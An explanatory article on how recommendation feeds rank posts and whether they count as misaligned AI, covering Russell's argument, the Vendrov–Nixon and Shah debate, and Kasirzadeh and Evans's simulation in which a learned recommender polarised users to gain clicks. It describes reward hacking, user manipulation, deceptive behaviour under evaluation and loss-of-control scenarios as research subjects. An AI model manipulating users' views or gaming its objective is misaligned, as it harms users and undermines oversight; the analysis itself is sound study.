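# Harms from Recommendation Algorithms and the Concerns of AI Safety

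## How do recommendation algorithms work, and what does AI safety research fear?

A recommendation algorithm is software that picks and orders items for a user from a much larger set. The items may be posts, videos, songs, products or other people's accounts, and the ordered list is the user's feed. Amazon introduced the first widely known large-scale version online in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique later. Twitter, for example, filled its feed almost entirely with posts from followed accounts, newest first, until 2016. Recommendation algorithms now select much of what billions of people read and watch, and critics blame them for compulsive use, misinformation and political hostility. Some critics describe them as artificial intelligence that is already out of control.

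AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Many researchers in the field worry about systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people then cannot stop. Whether a recommendation feed is such a system depends partly on what its software computes.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides recommendation into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then makes a quick, rough selection of candidates from the remaining items, which can number in the billions. In the ranking stage, the system scores each candidate for this user at this moment. Finally, the platform reorders the list for secondary purposes, such as keeping one author's posts from filling the screen.

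X (2026), the platform formerly called Twitter, describes its recommendation algorithm in the notes to its published code. Its "For You" feed draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts elsewhere on the platform that match the user's past activity. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked authors. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of fifteen reactions to each remaining candidate. Most of these are forms of engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Four are signs of displeasure: marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post.

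In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces the prediction step to one question: how did users similar to this one engage with posts similar to this one? The main data are records of users' behaviour. Narayanan estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Engineers put very little psychological theory into the model, which finds patterns in these records. Still, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan thinks these systems are powerful in the aggregate, because they find what will appeal to large numbers of people or to a particular niche.

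Once it has the probabilities, X multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products and sorts the candidates by the total:

score = sum of (weight of a reaction × probability of that reaction)

To see what the weights do, suppose a platform counts only likes and replies, with a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. For a given user, Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while Post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.06 chance of a reply.

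Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20

Post B: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.06) = 0.64

Post B ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If likes and replies both had a weight of 1, post A would lead by 0.11 to 0.10. B overtakes it once a reply counts for more than 1.2 likes. Penalties can reverse the order again. If the user also had a 0.01 chance of reporting post B, and a report had a weight of −50, B's score would drop to 0.14 and A would rank first.

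People choose the weights applied to the machine-learned probabilities, and real weights can be steeper than 10 to 1. Twitter released its formula in 2023, which no major platform had done before, according to Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets (or 54 likes), and a reply that the original poster answered for 75 retweets. Twitter stored these numbers outside the main code because staff adjusted them so often. Internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen show that Facebook once counted a reshare as 30 likes, then cut the figure to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation.

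### How far ahead the system looks

This ranking scores each post by the user's next reaction. Engineers could score posts in other ways, and their choice matters a good deal for the comparison with AI safety.

In *RecoMind*, a paper from Pinterest, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) call the usual recommender design a greedy one-step model. Engineers train it on past records to predict immediate reactions, and it shows the user the highest-scoring item. It is myopic, meaning that it counts only the next reaction.

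A bandit algorithm adds experiments to recommendation. It is named after a gambler at a row of slot machines, who must divide a budget between the machine that has paid best so far and machines nobody has tried. A platform has the same problem with a new video. When it shows the video to some users, it gives up a few likely clicks to learn who enjoys it. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) describes the contextual bandit, a version that takes the user's situation into account, as treating each recommendation as a one-step decision. An ordinary bandit learns from its choices but doesn't account for how one recommendation affects the response to the next.

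Reinforcement learning deals with that sequence directly. It trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise its total reward over time. In the set-up that Ben Ayed and colleagues use, the system starts from a state, which consists of a numerical profile of the user together with the latest items shown and the reactions to them. An action is the choice of one item. The reward, r, is the familiar weighted sum of predicted reactions. Training then aims to maximise the expected value of

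r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At zero, only the next reaction matters and the system is myopic again. As γ approaches 1 the planning horizon, or how far ahead the counted rewards reach, gets longer.

Suppose that, of the two invented posts, post B starts a quarrel that sours the visit, so the next post has a reward of only 0.20, while post A leaves the user in the mood for a post with a reward of 0.80. Over two steps with γ at 0.9, post A totals 0.20 + (0.9 × 0.80) = 0.92 and post B totals 0.64 + (0.9 × 0.20) = 0.82. The myopic system shows B and the two-step system shows A, though the two-step system picks the gentler post only because of the numbers chosen here. The sum includes the effect of any change in the user that raises later reward, which is why researchers worry about user tampering, a learned policy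 of changing users' opinions or interests so that they engage more later.

Reinforcement learning can train a recommender to pursue long-term rewards, but Ben Ayed and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it remained scarce in live web-scale systems. They blamed the difficulty of exploring hundreds of millions of items efficiently, and the cost and risk of replacing an existing system. Trial and error on real users can also worsen their experience, so the team trained its system against a simulator built from the existing one-step model. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) instead uses recorded sessions for training, reweighting them because another system chose the items. In a live test on a video platform, the system of Ben Ayed and colleagues increased the number of videos watched for more than 10 seconds by 15.81%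 over the standard approach. That is a large gain, but the training counted rewards only until the user left the platform, so the horizon was a single visit.

Whether a recommender uses reinforcement learning is a poor guide to how far ahead it plans. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning in its live recommender, where one choice of reward raised watch time by 0.21% in the main app and 0.71% in a lighter version. But *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by a university team and Kuaishou staff, applies reinforcement learning only to recommending the next item. A fixed second model supplies the reward, and the system does not plan a sequence of recommendations.

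Conversely, a platform can pursue users' return next month with software that never plans a sequence of posts, in which case its engineers do much of the looking ahead. Zhang (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, built a bandit algorithm that uses early signs to estimate rewards that may take weeks to arrive, and tested it on a service with hundreds of millions of users. At Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, searched for behaviour that precedes a change from rare to regular use over the following two weeks. Saving posts and exploring a subject in depth were good signs, while skimming across many subjects was a bad sign once the team had allowed for how much each person saw. Pinterest uses such signals to rank its home feed, search results and notifications. They work with ordinary prediction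 models as well as with reinforcement learning, which the team still calls difficult to deploy.

### What safety researchers fear

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes alignment as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Misalignment is a gap between what a system optimises and what its users, designers or society want from it.

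Such a gap often arises when designers optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they really want. Engagement is one example. A company may want loyal customers, advertising income and perhaps a decent public reputation, but as Narayanan points out, it has no good way to trace those back to one post shown at one moment, whereas it can record a click at once. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time after misleading and sexualised thumbnails had spread across the site. Safety researchers call it reward hacking when a system does well on the proxy but badly on what the proxy stood for. More capable systems tend to exploit a faulty reward further, according to research that Ji and colleagues cite, so improving the software can widen the gap.

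Bad proxies alone might only make products disappointing. The more serious fear is that systems will pursue instrumental goals, which are outcomes that help them earn reward later. Money, influence and continued operation are useful for almost any long-range objective, so a capable planner might pursue them even though nobody asked it to. Ji and colleagues give the example of an AI system told to maximise investment returns, for which manipulating the market would be an excellent strategy unless something ruled it out. They also cite a proof by Turner and colleagues that, under some standard assumptions, the best policies in the kind of decision problem described above tend to seek power. The argument depends on how far ahead a system plans, because one that counts only the next click gets no reward for influence it could use tomorrow. Ji and colleagues therefore mention short-sighted objectives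 as a possible safeguard, though one that makes systems less useful and may not hold.

A misaligned system could escape correction through deception or manipulation. A deceptive system might behave well during evaluation and differently afterwards. Ji and colleagues mention simulated organisms that evolved to reproduce more slowly when tested, which shows that selection can produce deceptive behaviour without a planner. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though writers disagree about whether it requires intent. Ji and colleagues list recommendation algorithms that shift their users' preferences among the early signs of manipulation.

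This line of thought ends in loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system or the process it is part of. The survey describes the catastrophic version as a series of steps: people build superintelligent systems, those systems pursue large-scale goals, the goals conflict with human intentions, and humanity loses control of its future. The conclusion follows only if every step holds. Today's feeds are not superintelligent, so any comparison with them has to rest on the other steps or on a broader idea of control.

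Researchers use "alignment" for several aims, so calling a feed "misaligned" conveys little unless one adds whose wishes it fails to meet. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three of these aims. Task reliability means that a system does what its developers want. Social judiciousness means that it does not create or worsen harmful social trends in the setting where people use it. Takeover avoidance concerns the targets that very powerful future systems might optimise for, and whether people could still interfere. A feed that maximises clicks as its owner intended succeeds at task reliability, but it may fail at social judiciousness by encouraging addiction or polarization. Neither result shows whether the feed is a small example of the takeover problem. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* (2022) similarly distinguished direct alignment with the operator from social alignment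 with the public, and judged that Twitter's system had achieved the first, with mixed results on the second.

### Four explanations of the harm

Suppose a feed does harm, and people lose evenings to it or come away angrier at their political opponents. The explanation closest to the AI safety literature is that the algorithm has learned that changing its users helps it meet its objective, and so it changes them. If that is right, the danger should grow as systems plan further ahead and models improve. A simpler explanation is individual weakness. People react in haste to things they would not choose on reflection, and a myopic system, which optimizes only for the immediate reaction, will show them more of those things if it predicts their reactions correctly.

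Other writers look for causes beyond the individual user. Group behaviour may cause much of the harm, as users copy and provoke one another and creators adapt to whatever spreads. If so, much of the harm should persist in a chronological feed. Company decisions may instead be the cause. Managers set the weights and targets, and Moehring and colleagues observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, while investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. If so, the harm should rise and fall with choices that identifiable people make. The explanations can overlap, and Narayanan regards many familiar problems of social media as joint products of users and algorithms, but each implies a different change that would be needed to stop the harm.

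## Why do some researchers call recommendation algorithms an early case of misaligned AI?

The best-known version of this claim comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and founded an AI safety research centre. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) is mainly about keeping control of machines more capable than people, but it uses social media to show what simple software can already do.

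### Russell's argument

Murray, in *Algorithms That Change Us*, quotes the passage, in which Russell remarks that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people. Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Companies typically design the algorithm to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents.
2. A user whose choices are easy to predict clicks more, because the algorithm can pick the right items.
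3. The algorithm can affect users' preferences, and it learns to do whatever raises its reward. It therefore learns to make users more predictable, where one might have expected it simply to find items they like.
4. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the changes push users towards extremes.
5. A really intelligent algorithm could do far more of the same.

Russell attached very large consequences to this, including the resurgence of fascism and perhaps the end of the European Union and NATO.

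A hypothetical example shows how an algorithm might get more clicks by making a user more predictable. Suppose a user wants football on half of all evenings and politics on the other half, and the algorithm can't tell which the user wants on a given evening. The user clicks on 20% of the posts that suit the evening and 2% of the rest, so the average is 11% whichever topic the algorithm shows. If the user lost interest in football and wanted politics every evening, the algorithm could reach 20% every time. Suppose it takes 50 posts to change the user's interests this way, and the user clicks on only 8% of them. The algorithm loses 1.5 clicks over those posts (50 × 0.03), then gains an average of 0.09 clicks on each later post, so it is ahead after another 17. A myopic system, which maximizes only immediate clicks, would not start this process because it lowers clicks at first.

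Making users more predictable isn't enough to increase clicks, since a user who reliably ignores everything is predictable too. Changing people's tastes is also hard, and the gain from doing so could be tiny compared with the gain from matching the tastes they already have. A recommendation can raise later clicks without changing what anyone wants. For example, someone who discovers a new channel may watch its other videos for weeks. If extreme political posts attract clicks immediately, an algorithm will show them whether or not they make anybody easier to predict.

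Russell has since stated the argument more cautiously. In his written evidence to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he says theoretical analysis and simulations "suggest" that recommenders manipulate users by changing their behaviour over a long period. He appeals to common sense for the link between extreme views and predictability. He blames the companies' secrecy for the lack of large experiments that could settle the matter, and asks for laws to give researchers access.

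getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI*, a summary of an undated interview with Russell, gives the argument in the language of reinforcement learning. A trained system reshapes its environment to earn more reward, and here the environment is the user's brain. Russell adds a mathematical point: hard optimisation of an incomplete objective pushes whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values. Suppose a person has eight hours to divide between a feed and sleep, and the objective counts only hours on the feed. The optimum is eight hours of scrolling and no sleep. The conclusion depends on the two competing for the same hours, and on the system having enough influence to move the person that far.

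In October 2026 Russell applied the same diagnosis to newer systems, in an interview about OpenAI's decision not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said a system is misaligned when it pursues a goal in ways that fail to serve human interests. Russell also regretted using the term "alignment" in 2014, because people take it to mean building machines that match human wishes perfectly, which Russell considers unattainable. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview for Estonian readers, Russell says that no single performance measure can include everything that matters. Russell's example is the chatbot, which companies train to please its users and which may therefore tell them what they expect to hear. The criticism applies to fixed objectives in general, including those used in recommendation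 feeds.

### A shared structure

Other people use "misaligned AI" in a simpler sense. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that feeds were "the first at-scale misaligned AIs" (quoted in a jasmi.news essay on flattering chatbots). In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he explains that feeds are very good at keeping people scrolling because they exploit something in the brain that overrides long-term preferences. This explanation relies on individual weakness and doesn't require anybody's preferences to change.

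People who call feeds an early case of misaligned AI may mean that feeds and future AI systems share a structure, because both optimise a proxy. Or they may mean that research on feeds will help with more powerful systems, or that the danger is the same and people are losing control. Writers often treat these as one claim, but safety researchers could learn very little from a feed that optimises a bad proxy, and people could still be able to switch it off.

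Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, call clickbait one of the earliest recognised examples of misalignment in recommenders. Yahoo and Facebook responded much as YouTube did to misleading thumbnails, by measuring how long readers stayed on a page, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. Companies later hired people to label clickbait and trained software to recognise more of it, which worked better than the hand-made measures. But Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes polarization, loss of trust and mental health problems to a structural gap between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimise and people's goals.

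Optimizing a proxy for what people want is extremely common. In his Senate testimony, Russell calls giving a machine a fixed objective the "standard model" of AI, and says the same plan underlies control theory, statistics, operations research and economics. A school that teaches to the test also has a proxy problem. If "misaligned AI" just meant a system that optimizes a proxy, feeds would be an early case only in being large and automated.

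It is also hard to say how misaligned a given feed is. In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's 2019 post, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a Netflix engineer was sure that people would rather have Netflix's recommendations than random ones, so in a basic sense the system was already aligned. But viewers may ask for uplifting documentaries and then watch true crime. If a service gave them the documentaries and more of them cancelled, the engineer didn't know what to conclude about their true preferences. Another commenter, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, proposed a minimal test of whether the user is better off because the system exists.

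Researchers at Stanford have since tried to measure the gap between what people value and what their feeds amplify, as Myers reports in *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*. The researcher Michael Bernstein thinks such measurements can help narrow the gap. They would also make the charge of misalignment more precise, but wouldn't settle whether the gap has anything to do with the risks from much more capable systems.

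### Would work on feeds help with AI safety?

Vendrov and Nixon thought it would. They wrote their post for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. They used "aligned recommender" to mean one that serves what users would want with more information and more time to think. For example, it might show users each month how they had divided their time between politics, sport and education, ask for their ideal division, and then adjust its recommendations to move closer to that division.

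Their main argument was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match or exceed human abilities in all areas. They listed five technical problems that anyone trying to align either AGI or recommendation algorithms would face.

One problem researchers could study in recommenders was robustness. Intelligence agencies and marketing companies constantly try to trick large recommenders, and they have more resources than any company's internal test team, so researchers could learn a lot from a system that withstood them. Another problem was how to learn people's values from ordinary language, which carries more information per second than clicks or ratings and may express values more faithfully. Researchers also needed to make better use of scarce human feedback, for instance by having the software choose which examples people should label. Recommenders have millions of users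 whose goals are more complicated than those in the toy environments researchers usually studied.

Safe AI systems may need to explain their choices and ask users what they really want, and conversational recommenders offer a way to test this. Many proposals for aligning AGI also rely on human judgement, so researchers need to know how biased or limited that judgement is. Recommender companies hold the largest records of actual human decisions, and they constantly try new ways of combining ratings and votes.

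These researchers were all drawn to recommendation algorithms by the fast feedback. A company can change a feed and see the results, whereas a researcher can theorise about AGI for years without finding out whether an idea works. Vendrov and Nixon also expected early successes to attract money and talent. They guessed that a field of 10 to 30 people, working for three to five years, could get companies to see a profit in aligned recommenders three years sooner.

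They also estimated the benefits. People spent about 100 million person-years annually on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would be a million years of healthy life each year. For AGI, they used an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that doubling the $10 million then spent on AI safety each year would cut the risk by about 1%. They guessed that solving the recommender problem would solve 1 to 10% of the AGI alignment problem, and estimated that this would cut AI risk by 0.01 to 0.1%.

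80,000 Hours valued the whole AI problem at 3 billion years of healthy life annually, so a cut of that size would be worth between 300,000 and 3 million years, about as much as the direct benefit. But Vendrov and Nixon could imagine the true share being 0.1% or 90%, which would change the result to 30,000 or 27 million years, a 900-fold difference from one guess. Vendrov had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything, and the two estimated about a 30% chance that their economic model was badly wrong.

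They also described ways that success in aligning recommenders could backfire. If people came to see recommenders as sympathetic and trustworthy, they might hand more decisions to AI. If the alignment methods then failed above some level of capability, this false confidence would have made a catastrophe more likely. The methods could also be used for harm. Software designed to reduce users' anger could be used to increase it, and a company could use its knowledge of users' long-term goals to make its product more addictive. Even a partly successful system might suppress justified anger, such as anger about genocide, and its mistakes would be harder to notice.

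A more serious objection, according to Vendrov and Nixon, is that companies might align recommenders anyway, in which case safety researchers should spend their time on something else.

Some advocates went further and said that aligning existing algorithms was the greatest priority. They hoped this work would recruit the thousands of engineers, scientists and politicians whose help AGI alignment might require, since people take a problem on their phones more seriously than one posed by a future machine. They also wanted recommenders to promote effective charities, animal welfare and concern for the distant future. Critics replied that this would align feeds with the advocates' values. A libertarian or a socialist could make the same case for promoting videos they favor, and most people who eat meat probably don't want to see films about farm animals.

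### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that Vendrov and Nixon had shown there was a problem to solve. In a post, they had described recommenders as extremely addictive and linked them to damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalization. In the comments, Shah went through their four sources and disregarded the two that were news articles. The third was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and Shah saw no connection between it and harmed relationships. The fourth did find that phones reduce cognitive capacity, but Shah argued that email could be the cause as easily as recommenders.

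In a separate note, Shah wrote that many of the supposed problems seem to have existed before recommenders did. Shah cited a podcast in which the interviewer pointed out to Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, that WhatsApp had led to bad outcomes despite having no recommendation algorithm. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, which Shah took as a point against blaming the algorithm. Shah still did not conclude that feeds were harmless, saying "who knows if there's a major problem", but was reluctant to defer to specialists because they might have taken up the subject because of bad arguments.

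Shah replied that anyone who wants to solve AGI alignment should work on it directly, because direct work should help more even if research on recommenders helps somewhat. Shah expected little spillover from that research in any case, partly because recommenders do not deliberately make plans in new situations.

In a note added to the post in October 2021, Vendrov conceded that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", but maintained that the case didn't depend on that evidence. Some changes, such as optimising for what users endorse on reflection or letting them state their wishes in plain language, looked good whether or not recommenders had done any harm.

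Shah also disagreed with that, arguing that people might use a plain-language interface to search for proof that their opponents are terrible, which could increase polarization. A system trained on too few considered judgements might recommend something awful that the examples never covered. Shah argued that without a specific problem to fix, nobody can be confident that a change will do more good than harm. This seems to be a good objection to confident forecasts of benefit, but a weaker one to small trials, since Vendrov and Nixon valued recommenders largely as a place to find out what works.

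### Did later alignment methods come from feeds?

There is now some evidence that ideas have mostly spread from AI safety to recommender design, rather than the reverse. Stray, Vendrov, Nixon and colleagues proposed that designers of recommenders borrow from AI alignment. They suggested inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated objective as an incomplete clue to what the designer wanted, and software that asks people the questions whose answers would teach it most. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon had already taken their ideas for using scarce feedback from existing AI safety proposals.

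Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies used to turn language models into helpful chatbots, has no evident origin in feeds. As Russell describes it, thousands of people ranked ChatGPT's possible answers by accuracy, politeness and other criteria. The system learned a measure of quality from these rankings and used it to improve its answers. The method resembles the clickbait detectors, since both learn from human labels and use the result to adjust what people see, but this doesn't show that one came from the other. The feedback in Russell's account also came from people who judged answers specifically to train the system, while feeds rely mainly on the reactions of ordinary users.

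Ideas and people have moved between the fields more freely than training methods have. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) has alignment experts among its authors, alongside specialists in law, journalism and psychology. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, lists Russell among the researchers on a Berkeley study of recommenders that shift their users' preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), on aligning both AI and institutions, cites several works on what it means for a recommender to give people what they want. Feeds have given alignment researchers examples and some useful questions about preferences. That is a good deal less than 1 to 10% of a solution, though nobody has really run the experiment Vendrov and Nixon proposed, which was to align a major recommender and see what researchers could learn from it.

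### From a bad feed to a loss of control

The claim that the danger is the same depends on Russell's fifth premise, that if a simple algorithm with a crude objective can do serious harm, a much more capable one should do worse. This assumes that the more capable algorithm would still optimize the same crude objective. Vendrov and Nixon expected better language understanding to make recommenders easier to align, because people could tell the recommenders what they wanted. Russell's point about incomplete objectives is a reason to doubt this, but only if the objective stays fixed while the system improves.

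So far, companies have been able to change their recommenders. Stray and colleagues describe the usual process, in which staff notice a problem, find a way to measure it and adjust the recommender. This can take months or years, and it favours problems that the designers and their friends happen to see. But as long as this process works, people have not lost control in the sense that safety researchers fear.

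Feeds may still be a warning about the people who run them. The jasmi.news essay observes that most users choose what indulges them and that platforms profit by supplying it. Its author is more pessimistic about AI alignment because of the failure to build feeds that people are happy with. If that is the lesson, the problem is incentives, which better training methods won't remove.

Feeds might also contribute to a later catastrophe, even if they don't resemble it. Some advocates call them an amplifier of existential risk because poor recommendations leave voters and politicians badly informed, and those politicians then make bad decisions about powerful AI. Feeds might also worsen tensions between countries and so encourage an AI race. Each of these steps is uncertain, and the advocates thought work on feeds made most sense for people who expected superintelligence to be more than ten years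 away.

In Russell's stronger version of the comparison, the feed is a small-scale example of the feared catastrophe, because the software gains influence over people as a means to its reward. This version depends on the assumption in premise 3 that a system trained on clicks learns that changing people increases its reward.

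## Would an algorithm that maximises engagement learn to change its users?

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, put Russell's assumption into mathematical form and tried it out on simulated users. They start from the Markov decision process, the formal version of the states, actions and rewards used in reinforcement learning. It has five parts:

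- S is the set of states. Here, a state s records how many posts of each kind the system has shown and how many of them the user clicked.
- A is the set of actions. An action a is the choice of a post, or of a batch of posts.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that showing a in state s leads to the new state s′, such as one with an extra click in it.
- R is the reward function, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
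- γ is the discount factor, the weight on later rewards.

Training searches for a policy π, a rule that picks an action in each state. This list doesn't include the user's opinions, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add them.

### From a post to an opinion to a click

Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice likes politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has the same record for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this example to show that clicks depend on something outside the record. They call it θ (theta), and it stands for the interests and opinions that affect a user's clicks but that the system never observes. What people read can change θ, so a recommendation can lead to reward by two routes:

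recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → hidden opinions → later clicks → reward

Designers want the system to increase engagement by finding posts the user already likes, but it can also do so by changing what the user likes.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) set two conditions for an instrumental goal: the system can cause an event, and the event increases its reward. They note that a causal diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but never establish one, because the effect along any arrow might be zero. If posts don't change users' opinions, or if the changed opinions don't produce extra clicks, the system gets no extra reward from the long route through those opinions.

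Kasirzadeh and Evans define when user tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it. Tampering is learnable if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at some point. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, with the same training, in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. In symbols, π(s) ≠ π′(s) for some state s, where π is the system's policy and π′ is the policy it would have learned in that imaginary world. Tampering can be learnable without any system exploiting it, because a system may fail to learn a tactic that would increase engagement.

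The definition of exploitation requires no intention or understanding of people, and it is very broad. It would cover a music service that plays a little jazz because listeners tend to grow fond of it, even if the listeners were delighted. Read literally, the definition also seems to include some myopic systems. If earlier posts have changed a user's tastes, a system that only adapts to the change may recommend something it would not have recommended if those tastes had not changed.

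### Tampering with the user or with the reward?

Everitt and colleagues had suggested a different label, reward tampering, which means that a system interferes with its own reward process, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates the reward. They wrote that social media algorithms may already do this if they influence their users' emotions to get more likes. The label can seem to fit because a user who clicks appears to be handing out the reward.

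Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. The reward function is the rule that a click is worth 1, and the system doesn't change that rule. The user is part of the environment, and changing the user's opinions changes T, the probability that a given post gets a click. A system that makes a user angrier so that angry posts get more clicks is therefore tampering with the environment. It would be tampering with the reward function if it altered its own code to count ignored posts as clicks.

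The classification affects which remedies work. Several of Everitt and colleagues' proposed remedies require that the hidden quantity has no effect on the states the system observes next. A feed doesn't meet this requirement, because users' hidden opinions affect their clicks, and the clicks are part of the state. Removing the clicks would leave the system with nothing to learn from.

One remedy from AI safety could also apply to recommendation algorithms. Designers could build a model of the user's tastes at the outset and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts, regardless of what the user does. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user. But someone who became interested in politics independently would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes, and Kasirzadeh and Evans know of no good way to distinguish that kind of change from one the system caused.

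### A system that learned to polarise

In their simulation, a recommender chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing post at each of 30 steps. There are five types of user, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
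| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built in a polarising effect. Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing post, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, but the centrist has no such reaction. The researchers capped the probability at 0.75 because a user who clicked on everything seemed unrealistic.

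Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and favours the action with the highest estimate. Large platforms would need a version that uses neural networks. They chose the basic version because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering would yield more reward. They set the discount factor γ at 0.999, so the last post counted almost as much as the first.

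After training, they ran 10,000 evaluation episodes for each user. For the two left-wing users, the recommender showed left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of an episode, which revealed the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. For right-wing users, the pattern was reversed. The centrist was shown posts that matched their original tastes. The same three phases appeared with four further users who were not included in the training.

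The centrist is useful evidence that the recommender was responding to the polarising effect and had not simply learned to show people things they dislike. But the researchers built this effect into the simulation, basing it on studies which found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. They describe their version as greatly simplified. The simulated users could not get bored and leave, and an opposing post could never persuade them. The experiment shows that if users can be polarised in this way, a standard learning method will find and use that weakness.

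Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the recommender with a much cruder one, which chose sources at random for the first third of an episode and then stuck to whichever had done best. It earned a similar number of clicks, which they find worrying because training kept producing the unsafe policy even though a safer one was about as good. The comparison is a little muddy, however, because about three of the crude system's ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so it also polarised partisan users by accident. Given the definition of exploitation, a cleaner test would be to train the same Q-learning system on users whose opinions never change.

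### How strong would the effect have to be?

A simplified version of the simulation shows when the tactic pays. Suppose a user clicks on friendly posts with probability 0.4 and on opposing posts with probability 0.1. Over 30 friendly posts, the system can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Now suppose each opposing post multiplies the 0.4 by 1.1, up to the cap of 0.75. Seven opposing posts would take it to 0.78, so the cap applies, and the expected total is

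(7 × 0.1) + (23 × 0.75) = 17.95

That is almost 50% more clicks, and seven is the best number of opposing posts to show.

The result depends heavily on the multiplier. A single opposing post at the start costs 0.3 clicks, and it has 29 later posts in which to earn them back. If the multiplier is m, each of those posts gains 0.4 × (m − 1) clicks, so the tactic breaks even when

m = 1 + 0.3 / (0.4 × 29) ≈ 1.026

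Showing more opposing posts requires a slightly larger multiplier to break even. So if the multiplier is below about 1.026, the best policy is not to try to change the user.

The example partly supports the earlier objection that changing people's tastes gains little compared with matching them. With a multiplier of 1.03, the best plan is to show four opposing posts, which raises the expected total only from 12 clicks to 12.11. Matching present tastes gains about 3 clicks. A system that always chose friendly posts would get 12, while one that chose at random between friendly and opposing posts would get only about 9, even with the polarising effect.

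But a system can pursue both gains. It can match people's tastes first and look for more afterwards, and when the matching is already good there may be few other ways to improve. It could also detect a gain as small as 0.11 clicks per 30-post session, even though the number of clicks would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.7. With about 5,000 sessions for each tactic, the expected difference would reach twice its standard error, a common statistical threshold. A platform with hundreds of millions of users would collect that many sessions very quickly.

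Discovering the tactic is the harder step. A person or process has to try four unpopular posts in a row and then credit them with clicks that come much later. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender chose from three actions, while a real one chooses from millions.

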